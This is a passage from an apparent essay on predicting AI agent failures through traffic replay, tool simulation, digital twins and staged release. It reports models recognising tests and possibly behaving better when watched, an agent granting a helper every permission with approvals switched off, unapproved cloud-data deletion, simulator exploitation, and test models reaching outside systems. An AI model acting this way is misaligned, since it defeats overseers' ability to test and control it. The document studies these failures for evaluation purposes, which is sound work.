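The first ratio compares the same model in the same test environment on two sets of openings, so it measures the effect of changed inputs. The second compares the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations with what GPT-5.4 did in the originals, so it measures how unfaithful the environment is. If one ratio is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel.

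The largest errors came mainly from imperfections in the replayed environment. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. They suspect that the main cause was running the replays through different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected. Tools are a harder problem because a web search or a file may return something different by the time of the replay. That may be why the worst forecast was for a misuse of the browser.

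The ratio for changed inputs is the study's closest measure of environment coupling, because GPT-5.4's own conversations reflect any change in how people wrote to it. But a factor of 2.5 is a loose limit, close to the 2.8-fold rise in the refund agent's breach rate when customers learned to press it. The ratio also includes changes unrelated to the model, which could hide or imitate an effect of coupling. The sample of GPT-5.4's conversations ended three weeks after release, too early for a slow feedback loop to show.

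For the typical kind of failure, rates also varied more from week to week under one model than they changed from one model to the next. Users learning about the model would cause such variation, but so would school holidays or a change in OpenAI's instructions to the model, and the study's data can't separate these causes. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which should help whatever the cause.

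The environment has improved since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied the model, describes a replay of GPT-5.5 on its own openings. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. To forecast a change, OpenAI now compares two replays,

r(5.6 → 5.5) / r(5.5 → 5.5),

so an error that affects both models equally drops out. It won't drop out if, say, the new model uses the browser more. The improvements also had a cost. They changed the software so much that OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. A developer who wants a track record should keep the old method running until its forecasts have been scored.

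### Whether the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in deployment, and the openings of real conversations contain fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. Separate copies of the model classified whole conversations as real or as tests. Monitors read the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and also for any thoughts about how someone would grade or oversee it. The traditional tests ranged from programming and mathematics problems to scenarios that tempt a model to deceive or cheat.

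| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning considers grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The classifier relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. When it mistook real traffic for a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A model can recognise a test without acting on it, but in the alignment tests the monitors also judged more often that thoughts about being tested had influenced what the model did.

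Models showed slightly fewer signs of suspicion in replayed traffic than in real traffic. One participant in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes this to tool errors and files that change unexpectedly, which make a model suspicious even in real use. If that is right, a sandbox without such problems would be unrealistic, and testers should leave some of them in.

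The close match may not last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks by its own employees. Signs of evaluation awareness appeared in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra still did better when OpenAI set aside the tasks in which either model showed signs of awareness, so openly stated suspicion does not explain the difference. This check would miss suspicion that a model never writes down. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), citing the system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, notes that it showed even more signs of awareness.

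### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

A tester needs only text to replay a chat. But a coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends network requests, sometimes hundreds of times in one task, and to replay its work the tester would have to restore everything those actions touch. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools by writing a plausible response to each of the agent's commands.

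They tried this on about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The tool simulator received four aids:

- The record of the original run. If the new agent issues the same command as the old one, it can get the same result, including any temporary failure of a service. This helps less as the new agent's path diverges from the old one.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can run commands there and return real output when they need nothing from outside.
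- A searchable collection of commands and responses from other conversations, which shows what each tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task, in random order, and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Every aid the team tested helped on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it mistook simulated runs for real ones about 42% of the time for both Sol and Astra.

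A run can look real to a judge and still give the wrong failure rate. The more relevant check compared GPT-5.4's failure rates in replays with simulated tools to those in its real work, and they were similar, within the margin of error. In the one forecast that was checked, replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring inside OpenAI found an increase of similar size. However, some of the openings for that replay came from tasks that a near-final version of Sol had already worked on. The forecast could therefore draw on situations that almost the same model had helped to create, which a developer normally doesn't have before a model's first use.

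### What replay restores and what it leaves out

Replay reproduces the odd requests, half-finished thoughts and long histories of real use in the proportions in which they occur, so it avoids many of the errors of user simulators. An outside evaluator can get part of this benefit from public data. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

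But the people and systems in a recording can't react to what the new model does. They carry on as they did before, like a recorded car in an open-loop driving test. In the refund shop, a customer wrote an angry third message in reply to a clerk's second refusal. If the new agent had offered store credit at the start, the customer might never have written it. Replay would accurately show how the agent handles that message, but not how often the agent will receive one like it.

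Replay uses the mix of situations that the old agent met, so it would give the shop the 2.4% forecast based on the clerks' records even if customers' response to the new agent raised the true rate to 3.8%. After a limited release, the shop could measure this gap by also replaying the new agent on the openings from that agent's own customers. The ratio of the two results, 3.8/2.4 or about 1.6, is the effect of the changed inputs, including any change that would have happened without the new agent.

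Williams and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, simulating several further turns instead of one response did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. This is evidence against strong coupling within a chat, because longer simulations should have produced better forecasts if users' replies to the new model often led to failures that a single response doesn't show. The result also fits with the modest effect of changed inputs and with how well the old WildChat conversations worked.

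The evidence for this finding is limited, though, because the study gives no figures for those experiments and errors from the test environment were large enough to hide a small gain. The extra turns also require a simulated user, and a poor simulation could cancel the benefit. Users probably treated successive GPT-5 models much alike because the models were similar, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the results would hold after a sudden change in a model's capabilities. Even a long simulated chat covers only one conversation, so it can't show what users learn across conversations or from each other.

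Coupling is likely to be stronger with agents than in chat. A chat user supplies new information with every message and can correct a misunderstanding, while a coding agent may take hundreds of steps without anyone stepping in, and each step can change the files the next one depends on. The tool simulator includes this loop within the replayed turn, so it is more than an open-loop test. It is least reliable when the new agent does something the old one never did, because the original record then offers little guidance.

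The replay also stops when the turn ends. In one replayed task, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge code. Astra gave the helper every available permission, turned off approval for individual actions and scheduled it. OpenAI's monitor flagged the excessive permissions, but the replay ended before the helper's first run. To find out what the helper would do with those permissions, a tester would have to keep the simulated workspace running for days and let the helper's changes accumulate.

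## Validating a digital twin before relying on it

A tester who wants the effects of an agent's actions to build up for months needs a simulation that keeps responding after the recorded data run out. A digital twin is a simulation of this kind for one real system, such as a power station, a phone network or the airspace over southern England. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine gave a widely used definition in their 2024 report *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins*. By this definition, a twin mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a real system, takes in new data from it, predicts what it will do, and informs decisions about it. The twin and the system therefore affect each other, because the data change the twin and its predictions change what people do to the system.

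A digital twin represents one real system, which an ordinary simulator need not do. A twin of the refund shop would represent that shop's customers, files and staff as they were this month, while a user simulator just simulates a plausible customer. This makes the twin easier to validate, because testers can compare its predictions with what happened in the shop.

### Verification, validation and uncertainty

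The National Academies distinguish three kinds of check. Verification tests whether the software correctly computes the model its builders had in mind. Validation tests whether that model represents the real system well enough for its intended use. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the predictions may be.

Suppose the refund shop builds a twin. Verification means checking that the program returns the breach rate it should, which is 1.35% if a tester sets the share of customers who press at 5%. Validation means finding out whether 5% of real customers press, since a correctly written program can still use the wrong share. Uncertainty quantification would replace a single forecast of 3.8% with a range such as 2.8% to 6.0%.

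Two engineering standards tie a model's credibility to a stated use. NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, has teams rate the evidence behind a result on several factors, including verification, validation, input data quality and the uncertainty of the result. V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for medical device models, bases the amount of evidence required on how heavily a decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Under V&V 40, the refund shop could use a rough twin to choose which of two agents to try first on a few hundred customers, because the trial would soon expose a bad choice. It would need much better evidence to skip the trial and release the agent to all customers.

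### A twin of UK airspace

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's leading provider of air traffic control. It has built a digital twin for training and testing AI air traffic controllers. The twin covers the high-altitude airspace that London's area controllers manage and an artificial sector where NATS trains new controllers. It draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016.

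*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, January 2026) presents an assurance case for the twin. An assurance case is a structured argument that divides one overall claim into smaller ones and states what evidence each needs. The overall claim is that the twin "has sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses". The intended use is to estimate what would happen if an agent gave certain instructions, so that developers can train and test agents. Using the twin to help control live traffic would require stricter thresholds and a separate safety argument.

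Keane and colleagues use accuracy to mean how closely the twin's output matches measurements, and fidelity to mean how realistically the twin represents the airspace. Fidelity depends on whether all the relevant parts are present, detailed enough and physically plausible, so a twin could predict every aircraft's position accurately and still lack fidelity because a manoeuvre was missing. Project Bluebird's twin, for example, did not yet support holding patterns, and it treated an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as one to fly at exactly that speed.

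The case contains eleven main claims, about the data, the virtual environment, the prediction of flight paths and the agents. The claims about flight paths illustrate all three kinds of check. To verify the software, the team can compare its copy of the training college's flight predictor with the original, whose results it knows. To validate the twin's own predictor, the team must show that the average predictions match real flights better than the industry's standard model does. To check the uncertainty estimates, it must show that ranges meant to contain 95% of outcomes do so.

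Some of this evidence already exists. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the team compared the simulated and real distributions of the time taken to reach the bottom of the descent, and found an earth mover's distance of 31.8 seconds between them. The team set no maximum acceptable distance and judged the match partly by whether the distributions looked similar. That is reasonable during development, but someone relying on the twin needs a limit. A difference of half a minute might be acceptable for forecasting how busy a sector will be, but not for testing how an agent avoids a conflict at the last moment.

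The claims about agents need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The connection between agent and twin preserves accuracy and fidelity | Tests that messages arrive complete, unaltered and correctly timed, ideally within one six-second radar update |
| Testers can assess agents on the measures that matter | Runs on varied dates, times and sectors, and on all 12 versions of the trainees' assessment. Agents must always keep aircraft safely separated and match experienced controllers on other measures |
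| Agents can explain their plans | Human controllers watch the agent's plans on a familiar display and judge whether it considered the right aircraft |

Keane and colleagues say that they do not yet claim to have assured the twin. Their assurance case lists the evidence the project still has to produce and the thresholds it must meet. They assume that they can assure the twin once and then connect different agents to it, but they warn that an agent and the twin might interact in ways that nobody could predict from checking each separately. I take that warning seriously because two agents can lead the same airspace into very different situations.

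### Traffic that follows a recording

Aircraft in the simulated sector respond to the agent's instructions, so the test is closed-loop there. But the twin can simulate one sector on a given day while the rest of the traffic follows the recording. Those recorded aircraft can't react to the agent, like the recorded cars in open-loop driving tests.

Suppose the agent slows a flight to avoid a conflict and hands it to the next sector two minutes late. The controller there might have to slow the aircraft behind it, or might refuse more traffic for a while, and the agent's own sector would then become more crowded. A test that uses recordings of the neighbouring sectors leaves out this feedback, so the agent could pass its problems on to them and might still get a good score.

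Existing agreements between sectors limit the problem. Controllers agree where and at what height a flight will cross the boundary, and the twin measures whether the agent complies. The more closely the agent complies, the less the neighbouring sectors have to react to, and the more reasonable it is to use a recording of them. However, the measure Keane and colleagues describe covers position and height but not time, so an agent could hand over flights late and still comply.

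A tester can find out how much this matters by also simulating the neighbouring sectors and checking whether the agent's scores change. Project Bluebird plans trials with several agents in several sectors, which could provide such a comparison. It also plans to run agents alongside live operations. This shadow trial would test the agents on current traffic, but data would flow only from the real airspace to the twin, so real pilots and controllers would never receive the agents' instructions or respond to them.

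### Why matching past data is not enough

Suppose the refund shop's human clerks granted forbidden refunds in 1.6% to 1.7% of conversations every month, and about 20% of customers pressed them. One twin assumes that the share of customers who press stays at 20%. Another uses the earlier equation, in which more customers press as forbidden refunds become more common. Over the clerks' narrow range, it predicts that 19.7% to 20.7% will press. Ordinary monthly variation could easily hide such a small difference, so both twins fit the records.

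The twin with a fixed share forecasts a breach rate of 2.4% for the new agent, while the twin with responsive customers forecasts 3.8%. The new agent will change its behaviour enough to reveal how customers respond, but the clerks never did, so another year of similar records would do little to show which forecast is right.

An AI controller might likewise direct traffic in patterns that no human controller used. Keane and colleagues propose defining the range of conditions that the data cover, so that the twin can warn an agent when its predictions are no longer reliable. This is a good safeguard if the range covers sequences of instructions as well as aircraft types and weather. Every instruction in a sequence might be common in the records even though nobody ever gave them in that order.

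The way testers measure prediction errors can also hide how those errors build up. Keane and colleagues plan to predict a flight for six seconds, or until the controller's next instruction, then return the simulated aircraft to its real position and predict again. This helps to locate errors, but the resets stop them from accumulating as they would in a test of an agent. Testers therefore also need to compare the twin with reality over the whole length of an agent's run.

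### Comparing the problems that the agent faces

One way to judge a digital twin is by the decisions it presents to an agent. *Toward Trustworthy Digital Twins in AI Agent-based Wireless Network Optimization* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) proposes this for agents that share out radio capacity in a phone network. Engineers usually check the twin's parts separately, for example by comparing simulated signal strengths and users' movements with real ones. But errors in different parts can interact, and some don't affect the agent's task. If a radio map with one-metre resolution leads to the same decisions as one with ten-centimetre resolution, the finer map uses more resources without improving the test.

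Tao and colleagues describe the real network and the twin as two Markov decision processes. In such a process, an agent observes a state *s* and chooses an action *a*. It then receives a reward R(s, a), and the next state follows with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*. The mismatch between the two processes is a form of bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states behave when an agent takes the same actions from each. In its usual form, the distance between a real state *s* and a simulated state *s′* is

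d(s, s′) = max over a of { |R(s, a) − R′(s′, a)| + γ W₁(P(· | s, a), P′(· | s′, a)) }.

The first term compares the immediate rewards. The second compares the distributions of next states, using the earth mover's distance with *d* itself as the distance between states. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later differences less weight. If γ is 0.9 and the rewards differ by 0.1 at every step, but the two processes otherwise match, then d = 0.1 + 0.9d. This gives d = 1, so the long-run error is ten times the error at each step.

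This distance helps to limit how much performance an agent can lose when it moves from the twin to the real network. Tao and colleagues tested this on a small network with one base station, a surveillance camera, a gaming laptop and a phone streaming live video. They built 100 candidate twins from 36 hours of data, trained an agent in each, and ran every agent on the real network. Twins with a lower mismatch produced agents with better worst-case performance. Accuracy in predicting the next step was a much weaker guide, and several accurate twins produced poor agents. When the team trained agents in only the five twins with the lowest mismatch, the best agent performed about as well as the best of all 100.

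This is good evidence for judging a twin by the agent's task, though it comes from only three devices and is more about training agents than predicting their failures. The method also depends on which data are available. Tao and colleagues collect data under the network's existing policy to avoid disrupting its service. They argue that this is enough because the network's rewards and transitions don't depend on the policy controlling it.

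That argument has two limits. First, the formula takes a maximum over every action, but the data contain no example of what follows an action that the existing policy never takes in a given state. Second, the state must include everything that affects the response to an action. In the refund shop, the agent sees the conversation but not the forum that the customer has read. The same refusal might end a conversation in the first month and provoke an argument in the sixth, so the transition probabilities would change with the agent's record. The method can account for this feedback only if the state includes what customers have learned and the data show how they learned it.

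### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

A tester can check a twin more directly by running several agents in both the twin and the real system. Let sᵢ be agent i's simulated score and tᵢ its real score. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²].

Here s̄ and t̄ are the average scores. Applying the same formula to the agents' ranks gives Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two tests rank the agents.

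Neither correlation directly measures how much performance is lost by choosing the wrong agent. Suppose three agents succeed in 90%, 88% and 60% of real tasks. One simulator swaps the top two, and another swaps the bottom two. Both have a rank correlation of 0.5, but the swapped agents' real success rates differ by two percentage points in the first case and 28 in the second. The mean maximum rank violation takes the size of these differences into account. For each agent, it finds the largest real difference in success rate from any agent that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all the agents. The result is about 1.3 percentage points for the first simulator and 18.7 for the second.

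A digital twin can also score perfectly on all three measures and still give the wrong failure rates. If every agent fails three times as often in reality as in the twin, both correlations are 1 and the penalty is zero. Anyone who wants to forecast a failure rate also has to check how far the twin's rates are from the real ones.

Robotics researchers have used these measures for several years. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong et al., 2020), an early study, examined Habitat, the simulator used in a 2019 contest for agents that navigate buildings. The researchers scanned a real room with cardboard obstacles into the simulator, then ran nine agents through the same routes in both. With the contest's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

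One cause was that the agents had learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator. When a simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along it, so the agents could take shortcuts around corners, whereas the real robot stopped. Kadian and colleagues tried different settings for sliding and for random errors in the robot's movement. With both turned off, the correlation for success rose to 0.844. On a measure that also rewards short routes, the number of pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36. Removing the random errors probably helped because, although real robots also make them, the simulator's were of the wrong kind.

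The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine agents and room for which they then reported the correlation. Even without that selection, a correlation of 0.844 across nine agents is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.97. Someone tuning a twin should set aside some agents and situations for the final check.

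Results from 2026 are mixed. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators using five models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The average rank correlations with real tests were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. Training the models further on a few simulated examples raised the highest of these to about 0.88, but too much training made the models respond less realistically to changed conditions. Further training also changes the agent under test, so it is less suitable for a company deciding whether to release a finished agent. With only five models, even a rank correlation of 0.9 would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

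Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces*, report much closer agreement between simulated and real scores for picking up objects, with a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98. They took the real scores from other studies instead of recreating each real scene, so the agreement did not depend on copying a particular room. The correlations for opening and closing things such as drawers were also positive, but less certain because fewer real trials were available.

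*Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real scores across 22 combinations of robot and task, with an average difference of about four points out of 100. This is useful evidence that the simulator can predict how well a robot will do. But the real scores range from 24 for stacking blocks to 100 for sorting fruit, and a simulator gets much of a high correlation just by scoring stacking lower than sorting. In the newer experiments, the team also trained a separate model for each task, so the result doesn't show how well the simulator ranks rival models.

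Three of the tasks have results for three different robots, which gives nine comparisons between two robots on the same task. The simulator ranked the robots in the wrong order in two of these, although their real scores were only about two points apart in both cases. In one comparison on choosing by colour, it got the order right but greatly understated the difference, as one robot scored 13 points more than the other in reality and only one point more in simulation.

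### Why people are harder to simulate than objects

A mug's weight and friction stay much the same from one robot to the next, so researchers can measure them once and reuse the measurements. But contact between objects can still be hard to simulate. In one Genie Sim experiment, the team tuned a sponge model in one physics program to match a recording, then moved the model to another program. There, the average position error rose from about 2.5 to 52 centimetres, and the robot could no longer lift the sponge. The team fixed the model by changing how the fingers and sponge pressed against each other.

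The real-world tests in these studies also resemble sandboxes. Kadian and colleagues returned the robot to a fixed starting point before each route, and it remembered nothing from earlier runs. Their correlation therefore shows that one resettable test predicts another, but not what would happen if a robot worked in the same home for a year while the family moved the furniture to suit it.

Customers and competitors adapt to the agent, and researchers can't reset them. Nor is there an equivalent of the laws of motion to fill gaps in the data on how a forum will react to a new trick. A useful twin is more plausible for airspace than for a market, because aircraft obey physics, and pilots and controllers follow procedures that limit how they respond. But delays can spread between sectors, and controllers may change their habits once they work beside an AI. The correlations from robotics are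 best read as evidence of what good simulation can achieve when the environment doesn't adapt.

### Perturbing the real system

The best evidence that a twin contains the right feedback loops comes from changing something in the real system and checking whether the twin responds the same way. *A Practical Recipe* includes a version of this test for robots. The team changed the lighting and image quality, the wording of instructions, the arrangement of objects, or the objects themselves. The team then rescaled each model's success rates so that the least harmful change scored 0 and the most harmful scored 1. The table gives the averages across models for two of the simulators.

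| Change | Real robots | REALM | VLA-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and image quality | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Wording | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Arrangement of objects | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

REALM ranked the four changes correctly by how harmful they were, while VLA-Arena made rearranged objects seem much more harmful than unfamiliar ones. A developer using VLA-Arena might therefore have worked on the wrong weakness. REALM also had the best average rank correlation of the simulators tested, but it still exaggerated the effect of wording.

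A test for coupling has to include a change that affects whoever responds to the agent. The refund shop could let its clerks make more exceptions for a few months, so that forbidden refunds rise from about 1.65% to 3% of conversations. The twin with a fixed share would still predict that 20% of customers press, while the twin with responsive customers would predict about 33% once word had spread. With 10,000 conversations a month, the shop could easily distinguish 20% from 33%. It would grant about 135 extra refunds a month, and it would need a comparable group of customers who don't hear about the exceptions, to rule out other causes. Customers might also respond differently to software than to clerks, so the result would reduce the uncertainty in the forecast but not remove it.

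Testers can compare a twin's predictions with records of how real airspace responded to storms and equipment failures, since nobody should create a dangerous conflict between aircraft for a test. Storms and failures usually change several things at once, so they are weaker evidence than a deliberate change.

### A validation checklist

Before relying on a twin, a tester should:

1. Write down the decision that the twin will inform and the size of error that would change it. If the refund shop's limit is 3%, an error of half a point matters much more when the forecast is 2.8% than when it is 1.5%.
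2. List everything in the twin that follows a recording or a fixed rule, and ask how its real counterpart would respond to the agent.
3. Verify the software on cases with known answers.
4. Compare predictions with real data that nobody used to build or tune the twin, over the full length of an agent's run and without resetting the twin to match reality along the way.
5. Check that the uncertainty ranges contain the real outcomes as often as they should.
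6. Record which states and actions the new agent reaches in the twin, and mark any for which there are few or no real data.
7. Run several agents, good and bad, in both the twin and the real system where this is safe. Report the rank correlation, the cost of any reversals and the errors in the failure rates.
8. Perturb the real system, or use a natural disturbance, and write down the twin's prediction before looking at the result. The direction, size and delay of the response should all match.
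9. Repeat the relevant checks when the agent or the real system changes, because the twin may no longer match the conditions in which it passed.

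## Measuring feedback during a staged release

A twin can narrow the range of likely breach rates, but the refund shop won't know how customers respond to its new agent until some of them deal with it. In a staged release, a developer deploys an agent in a growing part of its target environment and decides after each stage whether to continue. Early stages limit the damage an agent can do, but they also leave out some of the feedback loops, so a stage can go well because the loop that would cause a failure is still missing.

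### Which loops each stage closes

The most cautious stage is shadow running, in which the agent receives real inputs but the developer only records its outputs. At the refund shop, clerks would answer the customers while the agent drafted replies that nobody sent. Customers could not react to the agent, so no feedback loop would form. Shadow running does correct a mismatch between sandbox and real inputs, because the agent gets real messages in their real proportions. If 20% of customers press the clerks, the agent's breach rate in the shadow run will be 2.4%.

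Shadow running and sandboxes are safe only if the agent's outputs never reach real systems. According to Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models under test had reached other organisations' real systems. Testers therefore have to check the isolation before and during a test.

| Stage | Loops it closes | Loops still missing or weak |
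|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | None | All |
| A random 5% of customers | Each customer's own later requests, and the agent's notes in that customer's file | Forum posts, news reports, rivals' reactions |
| A whole region | Also local word of mouth and the habits of the region's staff | National news, retraining on data from every region |
| The whole firm | Nearly all | Reactions that begin only when other firms use similar agents |

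The second row assumes that the shop assigns each customer, rather than each conversation, to either the agent or a clerk. Otherwise a customer who learns to press the agent will probably get a clerk next time, and even the feedback from that customer's own learning won't reach the agent.

Suppose that all customers read the same forum, so they respond to the average breach rate across the whole market. If the agent serves 5% of the market and nobody else grants forbidden refunds, each of its breaches has only a twentieth of its full effect on that average. The loop gain falls from 0.645 to 0.645 × 0.05, or about 0.032, and the agent's breach rate settles at

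1.35 / (1 − 0.032) ≈ 1.4%.

The shop would probably think this confirms the sandbox's 1.35%, although the rate would be 3.8% after full release. If clerks serve the other 95% and break policy in 1.65% of conversations, the trial would show 2.4%, the same misleading rate as the shadow run. A self-contained region, where people hear only about local refunds, would show 3.8% once the agent served everyone there. However, if each pass round the loop takes a month, the rate would take most of a year to settle.

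A trial that compared the agent's customers with the clerks' customers would wrongly show that the agent had no effect on pressing, because both groups read the forum. If the agent served half the market, the share who press would rise from 20% to about 25% in both groups.

### Assigning whole groups

Cluster randomisation puts units that affect one another into the same group, then assigns each group as a whole. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured how much difference this makes on Airbnb, a website where hosts rent homes to guests. If Airbnb raises its fee on a random half of the homes, guests can book from the other half instead. The difference between the halves then exaggerates how many bookings Airbnb would lose by raising the fee on every home.

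The researchers ran two experiments side by side for six days in March 2019, on 2.6 million homes. They grouped homes that people tended to view in the same search, with at most 1,000 to a group. In a quarter of the groups, each home received a higher or lower fee at random. In the rest, all the homes in a group that were part of the experiment received the same fee. The higher fee cost 0.345 bookings per home in the first design and 0.277 in the second. (Airbnb multiplied the booking figures by an undisclosed constant, so only their ratio is informative.)

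Interference therefore accounted for at least 19.8% of the ordinary estimate, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. This is a minimum because guests also compare homes from different groups. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, a 2020 working paper by Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, had put the share at 32.6%, a figure people may still quote. That analysis also included newer homes, whose fees had not changed.

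Holtz and colleagues use a simple model that shows why interference can push an estimate either way:

Yᵢ = αᵢ + βZᵢ + γρᵢ + εᵢ.

Here Yᵢ is the number of bookings for home *i*, αᵢ is its usual level and εᵢ is random variation. Zᵢ is 1 if the home has the higher fee and 0 if not, and ρᵢ is the share of its competitors that have the higher fee. In an ordinary experiment ρ is about the same for homes with and without the higher fee, so comparing the two groups gives β. Raising every fee changes bookings by β + γ. On Airbnb β is negative and γ is positive, so the ordinary estimate overstates the drop in bookings. For pressing at the refund shop, β is zero and γ is positive, so the ordinary trial misses the effect entirely.

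In the month before the experiment, only about a fifth of hosts looked at another home in their own area, so the interference probably came from guests comparing homes rather than from hosts copying one another. But a six-day experiment could hardly have detected hosts slowly adjusting their prices, so the result provides little evidence about that feedback loop.

The main weakness of cluster randomisation is lost precision. Holtz and colleagues also tested a change to the prices that Airbnb suggests to hosts, on 4.6 million homes. Their best estimate was that interference caused 54% of the apparent effect, yet they couldn't rule out that it caused none, partly because many hosts ignore the suggestions. The refund shop would have the same difficulty. If conversations in one region have a correlation of just 0.001, then 10,000 of them contain as much information as

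10,000 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.001) ≈ 909

independent ones.

### Varying the share from area to area

A tester can also vary the share of people treated from area to area, then choose at random who receives the treatment within each area. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, did this in France with a programme that paid private agencies to help unemployed graduates find work. They assigned each of 235 areas a share of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and offered the programme to that share of eligible job seekers.

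After eight months, people with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people without one in the same areas. In an ordinary trial, that would have been the only comparison, and the programme would have looked like a success. But people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no programme, so much of the apparent gain had come from other job seekers. Recipients were only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job than if the programme had not existed, a difference that could easily be chance.

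The evidence for that loss is weaker than the evidence for the gain, since the loss is significant only at the 10% level. The loss should also have grown with the share of people treated, but Crépon and colleagues could not show that it did, perhaps because the trial was too small. However, the research network J-PAL reports that the loss was 7.7 points in the most competitive job markets, which supports their explanation because people should displace each other most there. J-PAL also reports that the gain had disappeared after 12 months, so a longer trial would have corrected the ordinary estimate too.

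For the refund shop, this design would measure how the breach rate rises as the agent serves a larger share of customers. The table assumes that regions are self-contained and that the remaining customers are served by clerks, who break policy in 1.65% of conversations.

| Share of the region's customers served by the agent | Agent's settled breach rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
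| 75% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Most of the rise comes in the second half of the release. A shop that drew a straight line through its results at 5% and 25% would forecast 3.0% for full release. I would therefore include at least a few regions at 100%, even if that means fewer at the shares in between. If customers react only after the news reports a scandal, the curve could be even flatter at first and then jump.

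### Switching a whole market on and off

When a market can't be divided, a tester can switch all of it between the old system and the new one, assigning each period to one or the other at random. Everyone then uses the same system at the same time, so no untreated neighbours distort the comparison. This works well for fast feedback loops. Two pricing programs that react to each other within minutes could settle many times in a day, and the tester could discard data from the first hour after each switch.

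When a test switches between versions from one period to the next, the effects of slow feedback loops carry over between periods. Holtz and colleagues point out that Airbnb's guests may return to the site for days or weeks before they book, so a booking in one period may reflect prices from an earlier one. Switching versions can also confuse people who come back and find a different service.

At the refund shop, carryover could reverse the result. Suppose the shop alternates months between clerks and the agent, and customers respond to the previous month's breach rate. Then 20% press in the agent's months, because customers remember the clerks, and 27% press in the clerks' months, because customers remember the agent. The shop would conclude that the agent makes customers less likely to press, when the opposite is true. Longer periods would fix this, but if each has to last most of a year,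 the shop will have few to compare.

### What one real run can reveal

Some researchers put an agent into the real world once or a few times and study closely what it does. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call these open-world evaluations in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, and they started CRUX, a project to run them regularly. In the first evaluation, they asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

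The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on writing and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent failed to find login details the team had given it earlier.

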